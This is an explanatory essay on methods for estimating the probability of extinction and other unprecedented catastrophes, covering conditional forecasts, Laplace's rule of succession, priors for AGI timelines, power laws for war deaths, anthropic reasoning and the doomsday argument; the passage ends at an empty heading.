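The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then thought of events that would raise that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030. The interviewee picked the best event, added detail to it and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates.

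A team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions, losing some of their meaning. For example, one interviewee had suggested the development of advanced AI that plans and is aware of its strategic position. The writers turned this into the question of whether Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose definition they used, would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. They also changed thresholds when a yes seemed too likely or too unlikely, which made the questions more informative but took them further from the original suggestions.

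### How much a question is worth

To rank the questions, the researchers calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the ultimate question. They measured uncertainty with a formula from information theory. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at 50%, where a person is least sure, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

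Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI and a 20% chance that a particular warning sign will appear. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%.

- Her uncertainty now, at 10%, is 0.469 bits.
- If the sign appears, it will be 0.881 bits, because 30% is closer to an even chance.
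- If the sign does not appear, it will be 0.286 bits.
- The average she expects is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.405 bits.
- The value of information is 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits, or about 14% of her present uncertainty.

A dramatic sign can be much less useful to ask about if it is unlikely to appear. If another event would raise Maya's estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, asking about it removes, on average, about 0.5% of her uncertainty.

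Testing all 75 questions thoroughly would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist, and 11 experts each rated a random selection from it. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%. The scores below are average percentages of uncertainty removed.

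| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and a panel of experts thinks the response has not noticeably reduced the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, moving freely, the internet, housing or work | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
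| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on computing is high, experts find AI very hard to align and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

An aligned system is one that reliably acts as people intend. The experts expected to learn most from whether anyone builds one, while the superforecasters expected to learn most from visible harm. The evidence for this difference is weak, as McCaslin and colleagues say. One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6% score in the second row. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

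The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. This supports the method, although the sites had never tried to find questions that bear on extinction. The scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they will change their minds. By a follow-up survey in early 2024, two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their July 2023 estimates of extinction risk. The researchers hope to check from 2030, as questions resolve, whether people update as they expected.

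### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A conditional forecast is what someone would believe on learning that an event had happened, not an estimate of what the event would cause. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask interviewees to limit themselves to causes.

The last row of the table shows why this matters. On average, the superforecasters would lower their estimate of extinction risk to about 0.8 times its original level if they learned that no aligned and highly capable AI existed by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the most likely reason for the absence of such a system may be that nobody has built a highly capable AI at all. If so, the lower estimate does not imply that failing to align AI would itself make people safer.

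Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 possible futures, nobody builds highly capable AI, and AI causes no extinctions. In another 300 futures, people build it and align it, and 15 of those end in extinction, perhaps through misuse. In the last 100 futures, people build it without aligning it, and 10 of those end in extinction. The overall risk is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. In the 700 futures without aligned AI, the risk is only 10 in 700, or 1.4%. But if people build highly capable AI, failing to align it doubles the risk from 5% to 10%.

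Whether anyone builds the technology is a confounder, because it affects both the condition and the outcome. A better question is how high the risk would be with and without alignment, given that highly capable AI exists. That removes one confounder, but others may remain. The treaty clause has the same weakness, since governments might sign a treaty because AI had started to look dangerous.

### When scenarios serve better

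A scenario describes one way that events could unfold, with or without a probability. Scenarios are often the better starting point when people don't yet know which events matter, because someone has to define an event before it can be the subject of a resolvable question. They also suit changes that happen together. A government planning for rapid AI progress may need to consider unemployment, scientific discovery and military competition at once, and separate forecasts would not show how they interact. Under deep uncertainty, RAND's analysts recommend looking for a plan that works well across many futures, which requires a varied set of scenarios more than a precise probability for each.

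A vivid scenario can mislead planners because it feels likely. Each added detail makes it easier to imagine but can only lower the chance that all of it will happen. Sempere warns that scenario planning can rely even more than forecasting does on the assumption that people know the broad shape of the future, and that it may give them no way to notice that none of their scenarios is any good. Planners can reduce this risk by listing early events that would count against each scenario and turning them into resolvable questions.

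## Finding a starting probability for an unprecedented event

Once a question is precise enough to settle, a forecaster needs a prior, or starting probability. An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but zero can't be the right prior. A new driver who has gone three weeks without a crash should not conclude that crashes are impossible. The oldest way to get a better figure comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

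### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace imagined a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance p of producing the event. Before the first trial he treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is known as a uniform prior. If the event has occurred in s of n trials, his rule gives the probability that it will occur in the next one:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

To see why, suppose a computer picks p by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It then runs each trial by drawing another random number, and the event occurs if that number is below p. After n trials there are n + 1 numbers on the line, counting p, and they divide it into n + 2 gaps. The next number is equally likely to land in any gap. If s of the earlier numbers lie below p, there are s + 1 gaps below it, so the probability that the event occurs on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

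The same picture covers longer periods. If the event has never occurred in n trials, p must be the lowest of n + 1 numbers, and the chance of that is 1/(n + 1). The chance of no event in n + m trials is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of getting through m more trials after getting through n, and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

chance of at least one event in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

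Now let each year be a trial and the event be human extinction by 2100, which is 74 years away. Counting from 1945, when nuclear weapons first existed, humanity has survived 81 trials, and the formula gives 74/156, or about 47%. Counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, roughly 200,000 years ago, it gives 74/200,075, or about 0.04%. Humanity's record is the same in both calculations, with no extinctions, but moving the starting point changes the answer more than a thousandfold.

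Other choices give intermediate estimates. *A toy model for technological existential risk* (RobertHarling, 2020) uses Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball means extinction. The paper estimates a 1% chance of extinction over the next century if there has been one draw per year since farming began, and 28% if the yearly draws began around 1770. The estimate is 62% with one draw for each year lived by each person since 1750, and 90% with one draw for every billion dollars of economic output. The last two figures are higher because population and output have grown so fast that most of the draws are still to come.

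### What the starting point does

A uniform prior gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial. Anyone who starts the count in 1945 therefore assumes an even chance that humanity would die out within a year, and a 91% chance within ten. Eighty-one years of survival bring the yearly figure down to about 1.2%, but that figure still mostly reflects the absurd starting assumption. A count from the origin of the species starts with the same assumption, but 200,000 years of survival outweigh it.

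Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from assuming ignorance but doesn't justify that assumption. More than one prior can also represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. With that prior, the count from 1945 gives about 28% instead of 47%.

Tom Davidson's post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes replacing the 50% with a figure taken from similar cases. For nuclear war, that could be how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war. If the chance in the first trial is 1 in X, the formula becomes:

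m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

Setting X to 2 recovers Laplace's version. Counting from 1945 gives 6.4% with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, and 0.7% with 1 in 10,000. So the starting year matters less than it first appeared to, but only because the result now depends mostly on the assumed first-year chance.

Choosing when to start counting is a case of the reference class problem. Every year since 1945 is both a year of human existence and a year with nuclear weapons, and counting cannot show which class to use for the next 74 years. Davidson proposes starting the count when the event became much more likely. Two countries could not fight a nuclear war until both had the weapons, so earlier years are irrelevant to that danger, but they count in full for asteroids, which could have struck at any time. "Extinction from any cause" includes both kinds of danger, so it makes more sense to estimate each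 danger over its own period than to look for one start that suits them all. Even for natural dangers, the evidence from humanity's long survival needs separate treatment because of observation selection effects.

If no start is clearly best, Davidson suggests averaging over several. A plain average of 47% and 0.04% is about 24%. A better average gives less weight to starts that predicted later events badly. Suppose someone in 1945 had given the two starts equal weight. Under the 1945 start, the chance of surviving the next 81 years was 1 in 82, while under the long count survival was nearly certain. By 2026 the weight on the 1945 start has fallen to about 1.2%, and the average is about 0.6%. The 1945 start loses so much weight because it made extinction likely almost at once. With a more sensible first-year probability, it would have lost much less.

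The length of a trial can also affect the result. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the conflict by making the trials infinitely short. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is then t/(T + t), which is 50% in the earthquake example. The probability of extinction, counting from 1945, rises only from 47% to 48%, because with 81 trials the choice of unit already made little difference.

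Their formula also handles events with a few precedents. After S events in T years, measured from the first event, the chance of no further event in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power −S. They mention three pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century, which gives a chance of about 11% for another by 2100. Even three events make this figure much less dependent on the prior than any figure for extinction.

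### The Lindy effect

Laplace's rule implies that whatever has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting about n more. This pattern is called the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where, according to an anecdote, people discussed comedians' careers. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) distinguishes a broad version, in which things that have lasted longer have longer expected futures, from a narrow one, in which the expected or median remaining life equals the present age.

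Ord's analysis centers on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate and shows no Lindy effect, since an old atom is no more durable than a new one. Ord shows that uncertainty about the hazard rate is enough to produce the effect, even in things that don't grow sturdier with age.

Suppose half of all new books have a 10% chance of going out of print each year, the other half have a 1% chance, and nobody can tell them apart. A new book's hazard, meaning its chance of going out of print in the next year, is then 5.5% on average. After 30 years about 4% of the fragile books are still in print, against 74% of the durable ones, so a surviving book is very probably durable and its hazard is about 1.5%. The estimate falls because survival is evidence that a book is durable, even though no book's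 own hazard has changed.

In Ord's general case the hazard rate is constant but could equally well be anything from 0 up to some maximum K. The chance of surviving to time t is then:

(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), so the chance of survival halves each time the age doubles. This is the narrow Lindy effect in its median form. It also holds if the hazard rises as a power of time, such as its square, provided the hazard's overall scale is uncertain in the same way. An observer can therefore be right to expect more remaining years from a thing as it ages, even while it is wearing out.

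The result has limits, and Ord sets them out:

- If the hazard rate cannot fall below some minimum, the effect fades. In the example of the books, the hazard stops falling once it reaches 1%.
- If the hazard rises exponentially, the effect disappears. This is the case for adult humans, and it is why nobody expects an 80-year-old to live to 160.
- The effect may hold only within a certain range of ages, so the estimates are least reliable for extremely long lifespans.

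Uncertainty about the hazard rate also matters when extending a one-year forecast to a century, as *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* discusses. A fixed 1% chance of nuclear war each year compounds to 63% over 100 years. But if 1% is the forecaster's average over many possible rates, each year without nuclear war is evidence for the lower ones. Under the modified version of Laplace's rule with X set to 100, the chance of nuclear war over the century is about 50%.

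The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the narrow Lindy effect in another way, which he also used for the doomsday argument about humanity's lifespan. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life, so its total life should be between 40/39 and 40 times its present age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on 44 Broadway plays running in 1993, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 had runs within the predicted range.

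*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* gives little weight to such successes. Gott's interval for the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, ran from about 3 more years to 4,800, and anyone could succeed with a range that wide. A harder test is the probability the method gives to very long lives, such as a chance of about 1 in 11 that *Nature* will last another 1,230 years. Ord adds that a method can be right on average and still be inaccurate. If we guessed in each year of every person's life that their remaining years would equal their present age, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, and most would be poor.

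Ord's result is hard to apply to humanity because it concerns one hazard of uncertain size that changes smoothly, whereas nuclear weapons added a new hazard to the old ones. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years is good evidence that the old hazards are small, but almost no evidence about the new one.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to repair Laplace's rule for a real question. Davidson asked when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He considered what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort the field was making and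 that it had not yet succeeded.

Laplace's rule gives that person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure and with 16 to go. It also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. Davidson therefore chose the first-trial probability by looking at four reference classes:

- Scientific fields often achieve their central aims. He listed 11 successes with a median time of 75 years, and after allowing for having picked successes, suggested 1 in 300 as a cautious figure and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one.
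- Technologies that transform work and society are rare. Assuming two in history, and allowing for the faster pace of modern progress, he got an upper limit of 1 in 130.
- Scientists were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade, which suggested a limit of 1 in 100.
- Mathematicians had solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. This class had the best data and, in his view, the least relevance.

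He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all four arguments fairly weak. Starting from 1 in 300, the probability by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%.

Davidson then tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the most computing power used to develop a single system, instead of as a calendar year. Both were growing fast, so there would be many more trials by 2036. The table gives the chance of AGI by that date. He derived the first-trial probabilities for researchers and computing from the yearly one, and his assumptions about growth also become bolder further down the table.

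| First-trial probability per year | Trials as years | Trials as research effort | Trials as computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| 1 in 100, counting from 2000 | 12% | 25% | 28% |

His overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. Laplace's rule leaves out that possibility, because under it any event becomes nearly certain given enough time.

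The first-trial probability mattered most. When each trial was one year, lowering it from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000 reduced the result from 12% to 0.5%. The start date mattered less. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cut the central estimate from 4% to 0.2%, but that gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only about 139 trials, and the result rose to 3%. The same weighting would help with many disputes about when to start counting.

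These figures are now out of date, and AI has progressed much faster than the central case assumed. Under Davidson's conservative assumption, the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. AI systems at the end of 2026 still don't meet Davidson's definition, but they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the leading laboratories' code.

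Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, so none of this shows that 8% was a bad prior, but it does show that the prior is of little use alone. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate should fall to 4.6%, so a person who used only this method would have grown more doubtful during five years of rapid progress. Suppose that this progress was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule then raises 4.6% to about 33%. The factor of ten is invented, and people will disagree about it, but it now affects the result more than anything in the table. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord thinks there still isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world.

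### Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones

Some unprecedented disasters are larger versions of familiar ones. No war has killed a billion people, but there have been many smaller wars, and a researcher can fit a curve to their sizes and extend it. The usual curve is a power law, under which each doubling of an event's size divides its probability by the same factor. Beard and colleagues list studies that use power laws for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares.

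Wars have some of the best data. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 largest, each with at least 7,061 battle deaths, fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. For a war above that threshold:

chance of at least x battle deaths = (x ÷ 7,061)^−(exponent − 1)

Wars of this size began about 28 times per century. With an exponent of 1.53, each has about a 0.19% chance of reaching a billion battle deaths. Multiplying by 28 gives an expected 0.052 such wars per century, or about a 5% chance of at least one.

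Other researchers have fitted slightly different exponents. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of about 1.5 to 1.7, depending on the dates and types of war. The next table shows the chance of at least one such war in a century for different exponents, with everything else held fixed.

| Battle deaths | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.53 | Exponent 1.7 |
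|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million, as in the Second World War | 44% | 37% | 11% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 8 billion | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.16% |

Changing the exponent by 0.2 alters the first row by a factor of four, the second by ten and the third by sixteen. The effect grows with each row because the exponent applies to the whole distance between the data and the disaster. Only the first row can be checked against another estimate, the 43% from Clauset's simulations, which drew war sizes from the historical record.

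The curve may also stop being valid somewhere beyond the largest known war. A power law has no maximum, but deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, and the last row would require nearly all of them to die in battle. Other curves fall much faster. One study in Beard and colleagues' collection used an exponential curve for influenza deaths, which makes extreme pandemics far rarer than a power law would.

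Knowing what produces a curve helps in judging how far it extends. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how annual battle deaths changed within wars from 1946 to 2008. In civil wars, a tenfold rise from one year to the next was about as common as a tenfold fall. A model built from such jumps reproduced the sizes of past wars, while models without escalation produced too few large ones. Very large civil wars tended to die down, which limited their size, but the study found no such tendency in wars between states. That is a reason to take the upper end of the curve more seriously for wars between states, although the detailed data covered only 22 of them, and none was fought with nuclear weapons on both sides.

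### Base rates against causal accounts

All these methods begin with a class of past cases. A forecaster could instead begin with the event itself and ask what would have to happen, step by step, for it to occur. In a comment on RobertHarling's post, Sempere preferred this approach for extinction and suggested studying close calls with nuclear weapons. Davidson calls starting from past cases the outside view and starting from the event itself the inside view.

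The main argument for base rates is that a causal story can be convincing but wrong. Many scholars believe that something made large wars rarer after 1945. Clauset counted one large war every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, compared with one every 6.2 years before that. Yet when he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful. Deterrence or trade might have reduced the risk, but chance alone could also explain the record. Someone who starts from the base rate is less likely to mistake a chance lull for a lasting change in risk.

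The same study also provides an argument for the other side. Clauset found that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it stood out clearly from chance, and he accepts that the risk may have changed moderately in the meantime. When disasters are rare and vary enormously in size, detecting a change in risk from the record alone takes a very long time. Understanding the causes can let us detect it much sooner. Laplace himself said that anyone who understood what governs the days would be far more confident of the next sunrise than his rule allowed.

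Base rates also depend on causal judgment, because choosing a reference class requires it. Some dangers have no meaningful yearly rate. The discussion of *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from step risks, which come with a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, while the danger from advanced AI is mainly a step risk. Decades without an AI disaster before anyone has built the technology are therefore weak evidence about what will happen when someone does.

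A base rate from mathematics recently stopped applying. Human mathematicians had settled notable conjectures at a rate of 1 in 170 per year, but in 2026 AI systems settled several famous ones within months. Superforecasters who relied on past trends also expected slower progress in AI than occurred.

Base rates deserve the most weight when the process that produced the record has not changed, as with asteroid impacts, and the least when something new has replaced it. Forecasters can check how informative the record is by varying the starting year, the definition of a trial and the reference class within defensible limits. The record is informative if the estimate barely changes. If the estimate moves from 0.04% to 47%, the number comes from the forecaster's choices, and even a rough account of the causes will be more useful.

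Most forecasters will want to start with the base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. They have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, someone who has already raised the chance of AGI by defining trials in terms of computing power cannot cite growth in computing power as a reason to raise it again.

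## Correcting for evidence that only survivors can see

A record of past disasters can mislead even if it is complete, because everyone who reads it is a survivor. If an asteroid had ended all life on Earth, no geologist would be here to find the crater. Researchers disagree about whether to raise estimates of natural dangers based on Earth's past to allow for this, and the answer affects how much our long survival should reassure us.

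### The anthropic shadow

The case for a correction comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. The title is their name for the catastrophes missing from our records because they would have left nobody here to record them. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in some past period with probability P, and people survive it with probability Q. Survivors then find the catastrophe in their past with probability:

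PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, then among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption happens on 500 and leaves survivors on 50 of them. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, 550 still have people. Only 50 of those 550, about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50%. Survivors who relied on their own record without correcting for this would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

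The gap widens as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If nobody can survive it, every inhabited planet has a history without one, however high P was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly cause extinction.

The problem mainly affects dangers that researchers estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They can estimate some other dangers without relying on Earth's record. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood shows that a collision with a black hole is very unlikely. The Moon's craters could help with asteroid estimates because they erode far more slowly than the Earth's, but in 2010 researchers could not date enough of them, and most of the large ones came from an unusual bombardment about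 four billion years ago.

### Whether survival is itself evidence

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. The 9% is how often survivors will find an eruption in their record if the chance of one is 50%. An estimator has to do the reverse and infer the chance from the record.

To see the difference, we can extend the example to eleven periods, keep Q at 0.1, and suppose that survivors find exactly one eruption. The chance of an eruption per period might be 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2, as the correction suggests.

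| Chance of an eruption per period | Probability of surviving all 11 periods | Probability of exactly one eruption, given survival | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.14% | 39% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 11 | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |

Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely with a 1 in 2 chance of eruption as with a 1 in 11 chance, which is the anthropic shadow. But surviving at all is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11, so the evidence as a whole favours 1 in 11 by a factor of 72. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same factor, so the correction for survival has cancelled out. It cancels because humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption whatever the value of P. Once we know that there was one eruption, we learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact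 that people survived it.

Whether to keep the correction depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. Someone who takes survival for granted, and asks only what survivors usually find, will use only the third column of the table and keep the correction.

Both approaches are right in some cases. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet because the researcher chose people who had reached 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be impressive evidence.

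To decide which case resembles ours, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on a Mars with no danger of extinction and studies Earth's history. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she has no reason to ignore Earth's survival. Jack, on Earth, can know everything about the two planets that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but it is hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

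The argument still needs a premise about chance. Thomas's is that people who know who they are and what time it is should match their credences to the known chances. Some philosophers start instead from an imagined state of ignorance, in which a person knows what the world may be like but not which observer they are. The result then depends on how that person counts observers. If they count how many planets would have survivors with a record like ours, they use all the columns and the correction cancels out, but the anthropic shadow returns if they count what share of the surviving planets would have such a record.

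Thomas admits that this choice is contentious. But under the alternative, ordinary reasoning about a coin toss could change if the toss affected how many people would ever live. This awkward result is a good reason to prefer Thomas's view, but it doesn't prove it.

### Evidence from the age of the Earth

Another response is to look for evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that would destroy or sterilise a planet. For most of these, such evidence is easy to find, because the other planets from Mercury to Neptune are still there and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old.

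The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived. For this danger, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They took the rate at which habitable planets formed from earlier simulations. If vacuum decay strikes a region once every τ years on average, the region lasts until time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The dates on which observers' planets formed should therefore follow this pattern:

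share of observers whose planet formed at time t ∝ rate of planet formation at t × e^(−t/τ)

If τ were short, few regions would survive long enough for planets to form late in them, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late enough to make a short τ unlikely. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion years.

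The physicist Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that the exponential factor belongs in the formula only if the catastrophe can also prevent planets from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so the date the Earth formed is not evidence of how often asteroids sterilise planets. The objection is correct, but the limit on vacuum decay still holds, because a region that had decayed could not form planets afterwards. Thomas thinks that even for vacuum decay there was no need to use the Earth's formation date. Counting the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as survival gives a stronger limit of about 4.5 billion years at the same 95% level.

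### A limit on natural extinction

Vacuum decay is an exotic danger, and most people would rather know about all the natural ones together. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the combined rate could be, using only how long humans have existed. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, the chance of lasting t years is:

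e^(−μt)

A species with a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as almost ruled out. They also give a lower but less certain limit, the rate at which a species would have a one in ten chance of lasting that long.

| Starting point | Years survived | Nearly certain limit per year | Less secure limit per year |
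|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over the 74 years to 2100, an annual rate of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.09%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a selection effect could have distorted these limits. Only a species that has developed science can date its own fossils, and developing science may take a long time. If developing science depends on a chance step that is equally likely in any year, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. This is because, if extinction were frequent, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, and would find that they had only a short history.

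The limits fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of such steps can vary greatly. Thomas would make no correction, because the fact that humans survived long enough to develop science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The dispute over the anthropic shadow therefore changes the estimated rate of natural extinction very little.

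Other species provide a check that depends less on our own luck in surviving. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both figures are consistent with the limits.

Narrow escapes from extinction would be a warning sign. The Toba eruption in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have been such an escape. Ćirković and his co-authors cite research suggesting that it left only about a thousand people alive, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to later evidence that communities in South Africa thrived through it and that most great apes suffered no population crash at the time. If humanity had survived only by extraordinary luck, we would expect clearer signs of near-extinction.

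### Why these limits exclude new technology

The calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so it leaves out nuclear weapons and all newer risks. Tegmark and Bostrom also exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes, but they apply their limit to particle accelerators, reasoning that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature.

A new danger could easily exceed the old limits. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower figure implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural extinction risk. The one in a thousand is assumed, and we can't use the fossil record to check whether it is too high.

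The limits are still useful for natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Someone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that air travel and other modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times. Others can ask for evidence of that increase.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument uses only our position in history, not a record of disasters. Gott, the astrophysicist who tested his rule on Broadway plays, first used it on the Berlin Wall. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) describes his visit to the wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think the moment was special, so he gave a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of the wall's life. If so, the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third and three times its current age. It came down 20 years later.

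At 95% confidence, the same rule gives a future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports testing his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his original paper appeared, with a success rate of 94.55%. As with the plays, the predicted ranges are wide and therefore easy to hit. It is harder to establish that we are observing humanity at a random moment. Gott says the rule would fail at a wedding because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. People living soon after the invention of nuclear weapons might be more like wedding guests than tourists at the Berlin Wall. He replies that most people live in populous centuries, which are also the centuries in which people make many discoveries, so we should not be surprised to live in one.

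Gott's version puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 0.04%, the same as Laplace's rule gives with the long count.

The other version, from the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, counts people instead of years. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) illustrates it with about 60 billion people born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are equally likely to be any person who ever lives, your chance of being roughly the 60 billionth is 1,000 times as high with the smaller total. By Bayes' rule, learning your birth rank then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, which would raise a credence of 1% to about 91%.

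The self-sampling assumption is the premise that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses related reasoning to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, which would add up to about 14% by 2100. But its limit applies to the number of future people, so a much smaller population could last far longer. Beard and colleagues found that writers had used doomsday arguments to support very different claims, from a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will end within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will end within a century.

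### The main replies

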